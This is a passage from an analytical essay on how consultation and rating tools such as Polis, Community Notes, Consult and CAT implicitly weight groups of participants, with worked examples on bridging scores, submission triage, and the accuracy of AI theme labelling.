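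Each group's rate enters the Polis product once, so two groups have half the influence each. A's effective weight is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, and B's is 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. After the split, A has two-thirds of the influence, and the effective weights become 0.83 for A and 1.67 for B.

How much one more supporter raises a statement's score depends on how many supporters it already has in that group. X has 60 supporters in B, so one more there raises its score by 1/60. It has 720 in A, so one more there raises it by only 1/720. The product therefore favors equal numbers of supporters in each group rather than equal rates of support. Blair and colleagues illustrate this with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people support. If 60% of each group supports it, the Polis score is 0.36. If 30 people in each group support it, the score is 0.43, even though most of the larger group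 doesn't. An office that wants proposals equally acceptable to everyone might not expect this.

### How stable the groups are

Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous one, so the final groups can depend on the order in which people voted. For 112 conversations, Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, with the same limits on that number. The recalculated number matched the one Polis had reported in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. Polis had reported five groups in three conversations, and the recalculation found five groups in 12.

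Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are better. Gelauff could not meaningfully reproduce the reported group memberships, because the public data contain only the final state and outsiders can't reconstruct how the software reached it. Random starting points don't explain the failure, since repeated runs from different ones gave identical groups in 98% of cases. A consultation report that says "participants fell into two camps" may therefore be describing the software's history as much as the public.

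Blair and colleagues tested the effect on rankings using ballots from 2,836 French voters, who had approved or disapproved of each of the 12 candidates in the 2007 presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had 47% approval. Two new bridging measures ranked him first, but a reconstruction of the Polis method ranked him 11th because of where its group boundaries happened to fall. The researchers then deleted votes from this election and an earlier one to imitate a consultation where people see only some of the statements. The Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once more than half of the votes were missing. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, its ranking at low voting rates was negatively correlated with its ranking from complete data. Ballots about a dozen politicians aren't typical consultation data, and the researchers formed the groups once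 instead of updating them. But votes in real conversations are very sparse. The median dataset in one public Polis collection has only 15.5% of the possible votes.

Their alternatives divide people many times, once for each of the other statements, with that statement's supporters on one side and its opponents on the other. A statement's bridging score is its average over all these divisions. One version, called pairwise disagreement, amounts to adding up how often each pair of the statement's supporters disagrees on other statements. Splitting A into identical halves can't affect this score, because no statement separates one half from the other.

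This moves the hidden weight from the groups to the list of statements. If participants submit ten rewordings of one complaint about parking, the parking dispute counts ten times in the average. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements. An office would also have to merge duplicates, and the choice of threshold would again affect the result.

### A spectrum in place of groups

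Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement across viewpoints without sorting people into groups. Volunteers write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A model predicts the rating that person u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

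Here μ is a general average and i_u is how generously the person rates. The *factors* f_u and f_n are positions on a spectrum that the model estimates from the ratings. Their product is positive if the person and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's *intercept*, which measures how helpful people find it regardless of viewpoint.

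The software fits numbers that predict the ratings well, with a penalty for large ones. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so if a note's support could come from either its quality or its political side, the model tends to attribute it to the political side.

Laprevotte (2026) sets out the current rules in *Needs More Ratings*. The main model publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other tests. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Other models handle particular topics and groups, and since late 2025 one has published some notes with fewer ratings. About 9% of notes are published.

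The weight the intercept gives each group depends on where the model places zero, so it can match a head count, an equal vote between the groups, or neither. Suppose the model places everyone in A at +1 and everyone in B at −1, and ignore the penalties. It fits a line through the two groups' approval rates, and the intercept depends on the line's height at zero. For statement X, the line falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and is at 0.6 at zero. For Y it is flat at 0.6, so the two tie. If the model instead places A at +0.5 and B at −2, the line for X is at 0.78 at zero, and X wins exactly as it would in a head count. The formula predicts the ratings equally well with either zero point, so the penalties determine where zero falls and therefore the hidden weight each group gets.

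#### Notes that lack ratings

The penalty also favours notes that attract many ratings. Take the part of each rating that the general average, the rater's generosity and the rater's viewpoint don't explain. By Laprevotte's calculation, a note with k ratings passes if the average of these leftovers is at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ k)

This comes to 0.76 for ten ratings, 0.47 for 50 and 0.42 for 200. A supporting rating can have a leftover below 0.40 if the rater is generous or shares the note's viewpoint, and an extra rating like this counts against the note. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other test, 34% already had an average above 0.40 and only needed more ratings of the same quality. Many will never get them, since 44% of the older notes in this position received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

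A shortage of ratings can look like a lack of agreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The median Greek note had 19 ratings, and the median note overall had 37. After adjusting for the number of ratings, they put the Greek rate at 11.7%, so Greek readers got fewer notes mostly because there were too few people to rate them.

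#### Opinions off the main axis

The same researchers refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and added a second axis. This cut the prediction error by 6% on ratings left out of the fitting, while a third axis added almost nothing. They interpret the first axis as left versus right. The second seems to reflect trust in institutions, since notes on COVID vaccines and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out along it.

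They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and only 11.7% of those furthest from it. Adding the second axis to the model wouldn't get the furthest notes published under the current rule, because they also get low intercepts in the two-axis model. Some may be less helpful. But the one-axis model doesn't capture why their scores are low. If people at one end of the second axis find a note helpful and people at the other end don't, the model mostly records the note as mediocre.

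For a platform deciding what to publish, that may be acceptable. A government department that used such a model on consultation responses would overlook a serious dispute about whether people trust the department. Polis maps opinion in two dimensions, so it can show more, but it would still miss a third.

### Shortlists, seats and voting power

Finding common ground does not necessarily give every group a share of the attention. Suppose an office will send a minister five statements, and A and B agree about nothing. Ten statements each have the support of 90% of A and nobody in B. Statement Z has the support of everyone in B and nobody in A. Both a head count and group-informed consensus fill the list with A's statements. Under group-informed consensus with smoothing, each of A's statements scores about 0.004 and Z scores about 0.001.

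Halpern and colleagues point out that choosing statements in this way is equivalent to electing a committee. One standard for such elections is *justified representation*. If n people choose k winners, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same candidate, at least one person must approve of a winner. Here n/k is 200, so B is just large enough and the list has to include Z. The guarantee is weak, because if a single member of B had supported one of A's statements, the office could leave Z out. But it applies to every group that is large enough and agrees on something, so nobody has to define the groups first.

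Missing votes make the standard harder to check. *Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (2021) separates lists that meet it for every way of filling in the gaps from lists that meet it for at least one. With 95% of votes missing, an office will rarely be able to guarantee that its list is the first kind. Halpern and colleagues instead estimate support from the votes already cast, and use those votes to choose which statements to show next. There is some evidence that participants notice the difference between methods. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, which Gelauff cites, people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by one from Polis.

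*Proportional Justified Representation* (2016) defines a stricter standard called *perfect representation*. A set of k winners meets it if the voters can be divided into k blocks of equal size, each matched with a different winner whom all its members approve. The blocks are like electoral districts of equal population, except that they group voters by opinion and nobody draws them before the vote.

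If an office does start with groups, dividing the places on a shortlist between them is like apportioning seats in a parliament. If the office divides the five places in proportion to size, A gets four and B gets one. Splitting A into halves doesn't change this, since each half gets two. Many parliaments also guarantee small units a minimum, and this can reward splitting. Suppose each group gets one place and the office shares out the rest by size, rounding to fill the list. A gets three places and B gets two. After A splits, its halves get two each and B drops to one. Group-informed consensus goes further and ignores size altogether, as the US Senate does.

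A group's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200, each votes as a bloc, and a statement needs more than 500 votes. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts the combinations of other blocs' votes in which a given bloc decides the result. A always decides, so B has 20% of the votes and no power. If A splits into two blocs of 400, any two of the three blocs form a majority, and the index gives each bloc a third of the power. But if the halves of A always vote alike, B still never decides anything. The index misses this because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely, whatever people think. It does capture the power of a veto. If a statement needs every group's approval, a group of 20 has as much power as a group of 800.

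### Should every group count equally?

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a defence against the "tyranny of the majority". It is meant to favour statements with 70–80% agreement in every group over ones that a couple of large groups could push through. An official who needs a policy to survive a change of government has good reason to want a list ranked this way.

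Giving groups equal weight also makes recruiting supporters to an open consultation less useful. Under group-informed consensus, 5,000 more members of A with the same views wouldn't raise A's agreement rate. But they might move the group boundaries, because the map and the clusters depend on where most people are.

A small group can count for far too much. If B had 20 members out of 1,000, its effective weight would be 25. This rules out using the score to measure public support, but it matters less if the office only wants to find common ground and publishes the head count beside the score.

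Vetoes are more troublesome. Suppose everyone in A and four people in B support one statement, and 20% of each group supports another. The first has 804 supporters and scores about 0.02. The second has 200 supporters and scores 0.04, so Polis ranks it higher. A veto can be fair if B consists of the people whose bedrooms would face the new road. But Polis groups people only by how they vote, so it would give the same power to people who were merely stubborn. A minimum level of overall support would keep the second statement off the list, but wouldn't help the first.

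Community Notes shows how opponents can use a veto. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 43,782 notes that appeared publicly between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that about 30% later lost their helpful status. Once a note was visible, people with views like its author's tended to add support, and people with opposing views tended to add negative ratings. Some of this is honest disagreement from people who hadn't seen the note before, but some is organised. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note correcting one of its claims. The note had been rated helpful within about three hours, and it lost that status about a day after the appeal. The Review found at least 20 similar appeals by that channel and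 another.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that could reduce the problem. It would publish a note if the support and opposition from each side compare well with those of several notes that X has already published, and if one more strongly negative rating wouldn't change that. In a test on past data, the rule would have published 75% of the notes that X did, plus another 35,945. A sample of raters judged these additional notes about as helpful as the ones that only X published. However, the rule won't stop a channel with 160,000 subscribers, because it guards against only one extra rating.

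Equal weight also gives people a reason to appear as a separate group. This is easy with fixed categories, since a trade association can register its regional branches as five organisations. It is harder on Polis, where the boundaries depend on everyone's votes, but a few dozen people could still form a tight cluster by voting identically on many statements. Fewer people may be enough, because Polis often recognises participants by a browser cookie, and someone who clears it can return as a new participant.

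An office could ignore groups below a minimum size, but it might then miss a demand that two small groups share. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (2025) gives an analogous example with six voters and a threshold of three. Three voters want party a, two want b with c as their second choice, and one wants c. Under two of the rules the paper examines, only a wins a place, although the other three voters all accept c and could have reached the threshold together.

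Offices can run their own analysis after voting closes, as Gelauff recommends, instead of accepting the groups they get. A simple check is to recalculate the ranking with two, three, four and five groups and see which statements stay near the top. For X and Y, the office could also just publish the agreement rates and group sizes. Officials would then know that X has 78% support and that most of B doesn't support it, which is more useful than either ranking.

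## Scoring which submissions are read first

Staff rarely have time to read every submission closely. A *priority score* is a number that determines which submissions they read or answer first, or which statements participants see first. The score only sets the order if staff eventually read everything, but if they run out of time, it also acts as a weight because it determines which submissions go unread.

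Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive, 200 from organisations and 9,800 from individuals, and staff can read 500 in full. All 200 organisations score high enough to be read in full, which leaves 300 places for individuals. Each individual therefore has about a 3% chance, and an organisation is about 33 times as likely to be read in full. If influence means being read in full, an organisation's effective weight is 20 and an individual's is 0.61, where the average across all submissions is 1.

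Ten individuals who independently spot the same flaw are still less likely to have it read than one organisation that spots it. If the office fills the 300 places by lottery, there is a 27% chance that staff read at least one of the ten letters, while they are certain to read the organisation's. A score that favours long letters can leave the individuals worse off than a lottery would. If all ten letters are short, staff may read none of them, and a hundred more short letters wouldn't help.

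### What goes into a score

A simple measure of relevance is how closely a submission's wording or meaning matches the proposal. This lowers the ranking of off-topic complaints, but also of submissions that point out something the proposal left out. If a bus plan never mentions wheelchairs, a letter about wheelchair access may be scored as irrelevant.

Length and citations are rough signs of effort and evidence, but also of free time, a law firm or a journal subscription, and chatbots now make both easy to produce. Novelty, or how little a submission resembles the others, helps to find rare points but also finds spam. Sender type is the most direct input, because it gives extra weight to organisations by name.

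Some tools score submissions by tone. *Representative ranking for deliberation in the public sphere* mentions that prominent newspapers have used classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit to filter or reorder reader comments to make discussions more civil. A similar filter on a consultation would push down submissions from people who are angry for a good reason.

It is hard to see how any mixture of these could be neutral. *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024) compared ways of ranking comments on news articles and found that the comments they put first differed dramatically in sentiment, relevance, vocabulary and readability. People also disagreed about quality, with journalists preferring positive, timely and complex replies and readers favouring comments that resembled the article and came from elite authors.

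Scoring can also disadvantage organisations. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, collected 786,197 comments sent to the EPA between 2010 and 2022, and 57% had their content only in an attachment. A score based only on the comment box would rank these near the bottom, including the many PDFs that organisations submit.

### Learning from past decisions

An office can also train a classifier to recognise "substantive" comments, using comments that staff have already sorted. *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments*, a 2025 paper from Cadmus, a consultancy that sells such services, suggests that software learn from past categorisation and help agencies prioritise comments by type of commenter and uniqueness of content. It lists the uniform treatment of short individual comments and industry's technical analyses as a limitation of the EPA's current process, though many commenters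 would consider that treatment fair.

If an office records unread submissions as not substantive, a classifier trained on its files can score a group lower just because staff read less of what that group sent. Suppose 200 organisations and 10,000 individuals send submissions, and 30% from each group contain a useful point. Staff read all the organisations' submissions and find 60 useful ones, then read 300 individuals' letters at random and find 90. With the other 9,700 letters recorded as not substantive, the files show useful points in 30% of the organisations' submissions and 0.9% of the individuals'. A classifier trained on these files will estimate that an organisation's submission is about 33 times as likely to be worth reading. It will also do well in an accuracy test that uses the same files.

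Leaving unread letters out of the training data solves the problem in this example, but it wouldn't correct for the readers' habits. If staff used to notice a point when a lawyer made it and miss it when a nurse did, the classifier will reproduce that pattern. Cadmus accepts that software may handle arguments poorly when they don't appear in its training data, and proposes sending cases with low confidence scores to a person. That is sensible, but a classifier can be wrong about an unfamiliar argument and still give a high confidence score.

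The consultancy estimates that AI could cut processing time by 30–40%, mostly by downloading, converting and standardizing comments, so an agency could get most of the saving without ranking submissions.

A general-purpose language model doesn't need an office's old files, but it may have its own slant. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked models for feedback on proposed US rules and compared the results with real comments. Most models agreed most with government commenters, sharing up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, sharing as little as 26%. The study tested models as commenters, not scorers, so it suggests a risk of bias in triage but doesn't measure it. That risk matters now because at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

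### How Polis rations attention

Polis uses a priority score to decide which statement a participant sees next. Small and colleagues give the formula as

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − n/5))]²

Here n is the number of votes on the statement, a is the smoothed share of those votes that are agreements, and p is the smoothed share that are passes. E is the statement's extremity, which is how far from the centre of the opinion map a participant would be if they agreed with that statement and voted on nothing else. The chance that a participant sees a statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements available to them.

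The score includes agreement because it may indicate consensus, passes because they suggest unclear wording, and extremity because extreme statements help place people on the map. The last term gives new statements a chance to be seen. It starts at 9 and falls to 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 2 after fifteen.

The formula makes a statement's first few votes very important. The priorities below assume an extremity of zero and leave out the agreement that Polis automatically records for a statement's author:

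| Votes so far | Priority |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 5 agree | 13.5 |
| 5 disagree | 0.37 |
| 5 pass | 0.01 |

Gelauff found a median of 128 statements and about 10,400 votes per conversation. In a conversation of that size, if the other statements had an average priority of 1, the one that five people passed on would come up only about once more. The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* correctly says that any accepted statement might appear to any participant at any time, but this one would rarely appear. The project's *Comment Routing* page acknowledges a debate about whether people pass on expert statements because of their technical language. If they do, passes from five confused participants could keep almost everyone else from seeing the most informative statement in the conversation.

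A submission's wording also affects its priority. "The council should close the library" and "The council should keep the library open" concern the same choice. But if the first ten voters all want to keep it open, the second version has 121 times the priority of the first, assuming equal extremity. After 30 unanimous votes, the ratio is 961.

Uneven exposure affects the results. The margin of error for a statement's agreement rate is about 7 percentage points with 200 votes and about 31 with ten. A low-priority statement also gets a larger share of its votes from people who keep voting for a long time, and they may not be typical. Small and colleagues add that early statements collect more votes than later ones, despite the boost for new statements.

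These effects are much weaker when there are few statements. Gelauff found that in conversations where participants tended to reach the end of the list, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements, so priority mostly changed the order in which people saw them. In open-ended conversations, the median participant voted on 15%.

Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug made Polis show all statements with equal probability. Gelauff could discover the bug because the code is public. Two consultations on the same platform could therefore have given the same statement very different exposure, without either organiser choosing that. The bug also offers a natural experiment on whether routing contributes to the high level of agreement in Polis conversations, if someone can work out which conversations it affected.

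Polis could also deliberately show every statement to some participants. In a 2025 discussion of the code, Colin Megill, one of the platform's developers, suggested a mix of about 30% topics personalised to the participant, 30% statements of general importance and 30% weighted random ones. Gelauff recommends that platforms record the probability of showing each statement, so that analysts can check how uneven the exposure was and partly correct for it.

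### Who influences US rules

Findings differ on how much advantage businesses have. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that early research found little sign of disproportionate business influence, while later work by Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence. According to Fan and Yao, one study by Yackee and Yackee found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules.

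An agency can cite a comment without changing the rule. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017–2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments with agencies' replies and final rules, in a collection of 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies. They linked about 18% of comments to a reply. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%.

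The same team found that agencies directly adopted the wording of 11% of the comments matched to provisions they modified, and 26% of those matched to provisions they added. These figures exclude comments on provisions that stayed the same. An agency could also have taken similar wording from a meeting or another comment. Only about 71% of the collected comments were usable, because some files were unreachable or unreadable.

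Fan and Yao looked more closely at 36 EPA rulemakings with 70,075 usable comments. They split the rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit, and checked which ones changed. The EPA revised 69% of obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But within the same rulemaking, the difference could not be distinguished from chance, and most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Whether commenters opposed or supported an obligation also made no clear difference, since the EPA revised 62% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter.

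Fan and Yao also compared editorial changes with substantive ones among 116 heavily discussed obligations. Organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the obligations that the EPA only reworded, but on 57% of those it changed in substance. This doesn't fit the idea that organisations simply get whatever they ask for. Fan and Yao think the inequality arises earlier, because only some people can find and understand the obligation that affects them. They had to guess which commenters were organisations from the titles of comments, and high-profile rules are overrepresented in their sample.

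All of these studies compare comments with what agencies did afterwards. This method doesn't distinguish a comment that officials read and rejected from one that nobody opened, so it doesn't show how much of any business advantage comes from the order in which officials read comments.

### Are sophisticated comments simply more useful?

One reply to this is that sophisticated comments have more influence because they are more helpful. Livermore, Eidelman and Grom (2018) make a good case for triage on these grounds in *Computationally Assisted Regulatory Participation*. They describe a haystack problem, in which an agency may fail to find the few highly substantive comments in a huge docket. In their case study of comments on the Clean Power Plan, an EPA proposal to limit power stations' greenhouse gas emissions, a basic text-analysis tool was imperfect but already useful for separating more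 substantive comments from less substantive ones.

The difficulty of finding useful points among thousands of comments is a good reason to read some comments first, but not to leave the rest unread. Suppose 60% of the 200 organisations and 5% of the 9,800 individuals each make a useful point that nobody else makes. Staff who read every organisation's submission and 300 individual letters chosen at random would find 120 points in the submissions and 15 in the letters. The other 475 of the 610 useful points would be in the unread letters. That number would be lower, perhaps much lower, if individuals repeat one another, but staff can't know by how much until they look at those letters.

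A comment's usefulness to an agency also depends on the risk of a lawsuit. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, distinguish arguments from technical expertise, arguments about balancing competing interests, and arguments from a community's history and experience. Courts generally hold agencies to account for ignoring the first two, especially technical ones, so agencies have little incentive to seek out the third. A technical comment may therefore be useful because it improves the rule or because the agency could lose a lawsuit by ignoring it, and a classifier trained on agencies' past replies can't separate these reasons.

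Holm and Goodwin's earlier study of five energy and environmental proposals partly supports the reply. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new or local information. But organised groups sent enormous submissions that seemed designed for "packing the record" before litigation, which isn't obviously helpful either. Both authors work for the Center for Progressive Reform and want to make participation easier for ordinary people.

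Livermore and colleagues also describe a forest problem, in which an agency that treats every comment separately misses patterns across them. A hundred brief complaints about one clinic's waiting list may reveal something that no single complaint does. Scoring submissions one at a time will miss this, however accurate the scores are.

### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Mitchell, Agle and Wood's 1997 theory of stakeholder salience helps describe what a score rewards. They proposed that managers give a group more priority the more they see it as having power, legitimacy and urgency. A water company that can take a regulator to court has power, and a respected scientific body has legitimacy. A family whose house floods with sewage every winter has an urgent and legitimate claim but little power. Mitchell, Agle and Wood call such a group *dependent* because it needs someone more powerful to take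 up its case.

Sender type and legal argument mostly reflect power, and citations reflect a certain kind of legitimacy. None of the usual ingredients measures urgency, so the score omits it unless somebody adds it. The theory describes whom managers notice, not whom they ought to notice, so a score that matches it perfectly could still be unfair. But an office can use the theory to check which attribute each ingredient of its score represents. If most of the points come from power, the office will have trouble defending the score as a measure of usefulness.

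### Two lanes

Some offices avoid a single ranking by having software sort some submissions and people review others. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses: 48,345 from four campaigns, 1,605 through an online questionnaire, and 164 by email or post. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, its Consult tool sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Policy experts individually reviewed the long submissions sent by email or post from water companies, regulators, environmental groups and others.

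At most 164 submissions, or 0.3% of the total, received this separate treatment. The section on them takes up eight of the 81 pages (10%) in the Commission's summary of responses. Page space is a crude measure of influence, and careful human reading matters more for a regulator's detailed analysis than for a tick-box answer. The Commission also openly described the arrangement and summarised stakeholders under five headings, so readers can see who was treated separately.

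Nationalisation was the most common theme in the free-text answers to several questions, appearing in 19–28% of them. The stakeholder summaries on company ownership discuss transparency, investment and governance, but never mention nationalisation by name. The difference may reflect who wrote long submissions rather than how staff read them. Still, a minister who read only the stakeholder section would get a very different impression of what people wanted.

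The lanes didn't follow status exactly, because the software also processed responses from organisations that used the online questionnaire. Responses in the software lane were also the first to be summarised publicly. The Independent Water Commission (2025) covered only responses in the questionnaire's format in its interim summary of June 2025, and said it was considering the others separately. Anyone relying on published summaries had to wait seven more weeks to learn what was in the long submissions.

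### Sharing out the reading time

An office can keep a score and still protect people who rank badly on it. It can set quotas for each constituency, read a random sample, or reserve places for rare points. In the example with 10,000 submissions, the chance that staff read at least one submission making a given point depends on the rule:

| How staff fill 500 places | Point from 1 organisation | Point from 3 individuals | Point from 98 individuals |
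|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 organisations, 300 random individuals | 100% | 9% | 95% |
| Quota of 100 organisations and 400 individuals, each at random | 50% | 12% | 98% |
| 500 at random from everyone | 5% | 14% | 99% |
| All organisations, 200 random individuals, 100 places for rare points | 100% | 62% | 87% |

The last row is based on an assumed 60% chance that software puts the three individuals' point in a reserved place. Quotas and lotteries barely help with rare points, even when they take many places away from organisations. Reserved places help a lot if the software can find those points.

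Quotas are easy to announce and check, and they suit an office that wants to hear from every constituency. But they depend on knowing which constituency each commenter belongs to. In Fan and Yao's data, a loose rule labelled 28.6% of commenters as organisations and a strict rule 14.4%, so the choice of rule could about double the number competing for the organisations' quota.

Reading a random sample of the unread letters requires no categories and lets staff see what the score is missing. But if staff read 100 random letters from an unread pile of 9,500 and find none useful, 3% of the pile, or 285 letters, could still plausibly be useful.

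Reserved places are the easiest to game. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) gives an example about extending a night-bus network, in which only one supporting argument mentions the climate. If someone replaces it with an empty sentence labelled "climate", a method that only counts distinct labels gives the same result. The paper's own rule gives the empty sentence a score of zero, because nobody has endorsed it and it isn't linked to anything that anyone has endorsed. That works against empty submissions, but a good point that nobody else has noticed has no endorsements either. An office with 100 reserved places can let some of them go to nonsense, so a quick look by a person is probably the better check.

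The office could instead fill the list using justified representation, a standard for choosing committees. With 500 places for 10,000 people, this would guarantee representation only to groups of at least 20 who make the same point, so three people with a rare point could be left out. The office would also need to know who makes which point before anyone has read the letters.

An office that mainly wants evidence should probably first read the submissions most likely to contain it, set aside a generous share of places for submissions that make rare points, and use a smaller random sample to check the score. If the office has promised everyone a hearing, it will break that promise to 9,500 people however it allocates the 500 places.

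## Sorting text into themes and summaries

Software can process the letters that staff have no time to read. It usually labels each point in a letter. Officials then see a summary or a table of themes and counts, and may never open the letters. A point can still be left out because nobody created a theme for it or its theme was too small to mention.

### How Consult and CAT find themes

The UK government's Consult and the Department for Transport's CAT both use a language model to propose themes and then assign them to answers. Officials can reword, merge, split or delete the proposed themes, and they approve the list before the model assigns them. Consult has supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the government's *Innovation and prototyping*. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the Department for Transport has rolled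 out CAT.

Consult's public code shows how much merging can happen between the first themes and the short list. According to the Incubator for AI's *API reference*, the software by default reads answers in batches of 50 and asks the model for themes from each batch. A question with 10,000 answers has 200 batches, so if each produces ten themes, the software starts with 2,000. It then combines similar themes repeatedly until no more than 30 remain or the merging stalls. The documentation describes this step as having no "artificial target", but a limit of 30 still makes rare points more likely to be merged into broader themes. An optional, stricter clustering function aims for ten themes and normally returns only those that meet a 10% threshold for significance. Users who know about these defaults can change them.

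CAT runs a model several times over the same answers, shuffled into a different order each time, and merges the resulting lists. It assigns a theme to an answer only if a majority of its models agree. It also keeps a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that may matter for policy.

### What the accuracy scores measure

The evaluations of both tools rely on a score called *F1*. It combines precision, the share of the software's labels that a reviewer agrees with, and recall, the share of the reviewer's labels that the software found:

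F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the software assigns themes A and B and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8.

The largest test had 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses from a 2025 consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. The Incubator for AI reports an average F1 of 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of responses, whereas two reviewers gave identical labels for 65%.

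The design of this consistency test favoured Consult over people, because reviewers saw Consult's labels first and corrected the ones they disagreed with. Suppose two reviewers each independently keep all of Consult's labels on 80% of responses and make different changes to the rest. They would fully agree with each other on only about 64% of responses. Consult would therefore score higher even if it were no better than a third reviewer.

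CAT's results also suggest that software scores higher when the people it is compared with start from its labels. CAT's F1 was 0.75 against people who had labelled the answers independently and 0.93 against people who had corrected its labels. The two comparisons used different questions, which may also explain some of the gap.

Reviewers of the benefits consultation added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498, so Consult had missed a net of about one label for every six responses. If the missing labels are spread evenly across themes, the ranking of themes won't change much, but they may be concentrated in some themes.

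In an earlier test of Consult on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, the Incubator for AI found that a few themes accounted for most of the reviewers' corrections. On one question, Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277. After the corrections, A had 250 and B had 329. The evaluation describes the effect on rankings as negligible, although the most common theme on this question had changed from A to B.

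#### The campaign responses

The headline scores for the benefits consultation leave out responses from a campaign run through a third-party website. Among other things, the campaign asked people how losing Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) would affect them or someone they cared for. An annex to the evaluation covers these responses separately.

Two reviewers first checked 1,000 responses to each of three questions. Consult's F1 score was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other. The F1 score between the two reviewers was about 0.48. In a second round, with one reviewer and 500 responses per question, Consult's score rose to 0.86.

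The Incubator for AI finds these results encouraging overall. But the evaluation doesn't explain why the score nearly doubled, and the second round had no second reviewer for comparison. In the main test, policy experts gave feedback on the themes between rounds, so clearer themes may have raised the score here too. The later reviewers may also have been more willing to accept what they saw. In the first round, people had much more trouble agreeing on what campaign respondents were saying than on the main responses. A department that quotes 0.816 for the whole consultation would therefore overstate how reliable the labels are for people who responded through a campaign.

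#### Finding the themes in the first place

Testing whether software finds the right themes is harder than testing whether it assigns them correctly. In the Department for Transport's stricter test, people drew up 165 themes for 11 questions without seeing CAT's list. CAT found about 75% of them unaided, ranging from 57% to 85% across questions. In live pilots covering 32 questions, it found 90% of the themes on the final list, but officials had made that list by editing CAT's own suggestions.

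Half of the themes CAT proposed in the stricter test matched nothing on the human list. Some may have been real points that people missed, and others trivial or made up. The department couldn't say how many were of each kind, because it used a language model to match the two lists.

### Equal accuracy doesn't mean equal weight

The benefits evaluation also compared respondents by disability:

| Has a disability or health condition | F1 | Responses marked "None of the above" |
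|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.819 | 4.41% |
| No | 0.815 | 4.39% |
| Prefer not to say | 0.808 | 5.80% |

Reviewers chose "None of the above" when a response made a point outside the list of themes. These figures are good evidence that Consult labels disabled people's answers about as accurately as other people's, but they don't show that disabled people have equal influence on the result.

Software can have the same F1 score for two groups and still give one group's points more weight, because F1 treats an extra label and a missing label alike. Suppose each person in one group makes two points and the software records three, including both real ones. Each person in another group makes three points and the software records two of them. F1 is 0.8 for both groups, but the software records 1.5 points for every point the first group makes and 0.67 for every point the second group makes. The second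 group's points therefore count for less than half as much.

A theme missing from the list also has little effect on F1, which only compares labels that are on it. The "None of the above" rate is a partial check for missing themes. Reviewers used that option for 4.5% of responses, which the Incubator for AI takes as reassurance that the list omitted no common theme. That seems reasonable, but on a question with 5,000 responses, 4.5% would be 225 people, and the rate doesn't show whether they made the same point or different ones.

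#### A concern that falls below the floor

Even perfect labels can leave a constituency with no influence if officials ignore small themes. Suppose 1,000 people respond to a plan for new bus stops. Fifty of them use wheelchairs, and 40 of those say the platforms are too high to board from. The software labels every response correctly, so F1 is 1 for wheelchair users and for everyone else.

If the report includes only themes that at least 5% of the 1,000 respondents raise, it leaves out the problem with the platforms. That problem affects 40 of the 50 wheelchair users who responded, but those 40 people are only 4% of all respondents. A complaint about the colour of the shelters is included if 60 of the other 950 people mention it. Without support from other respondents, all 50 wheelchair users would have to mention the platforms to meet the 5% threshold, and a group of 49 could never meet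 it.

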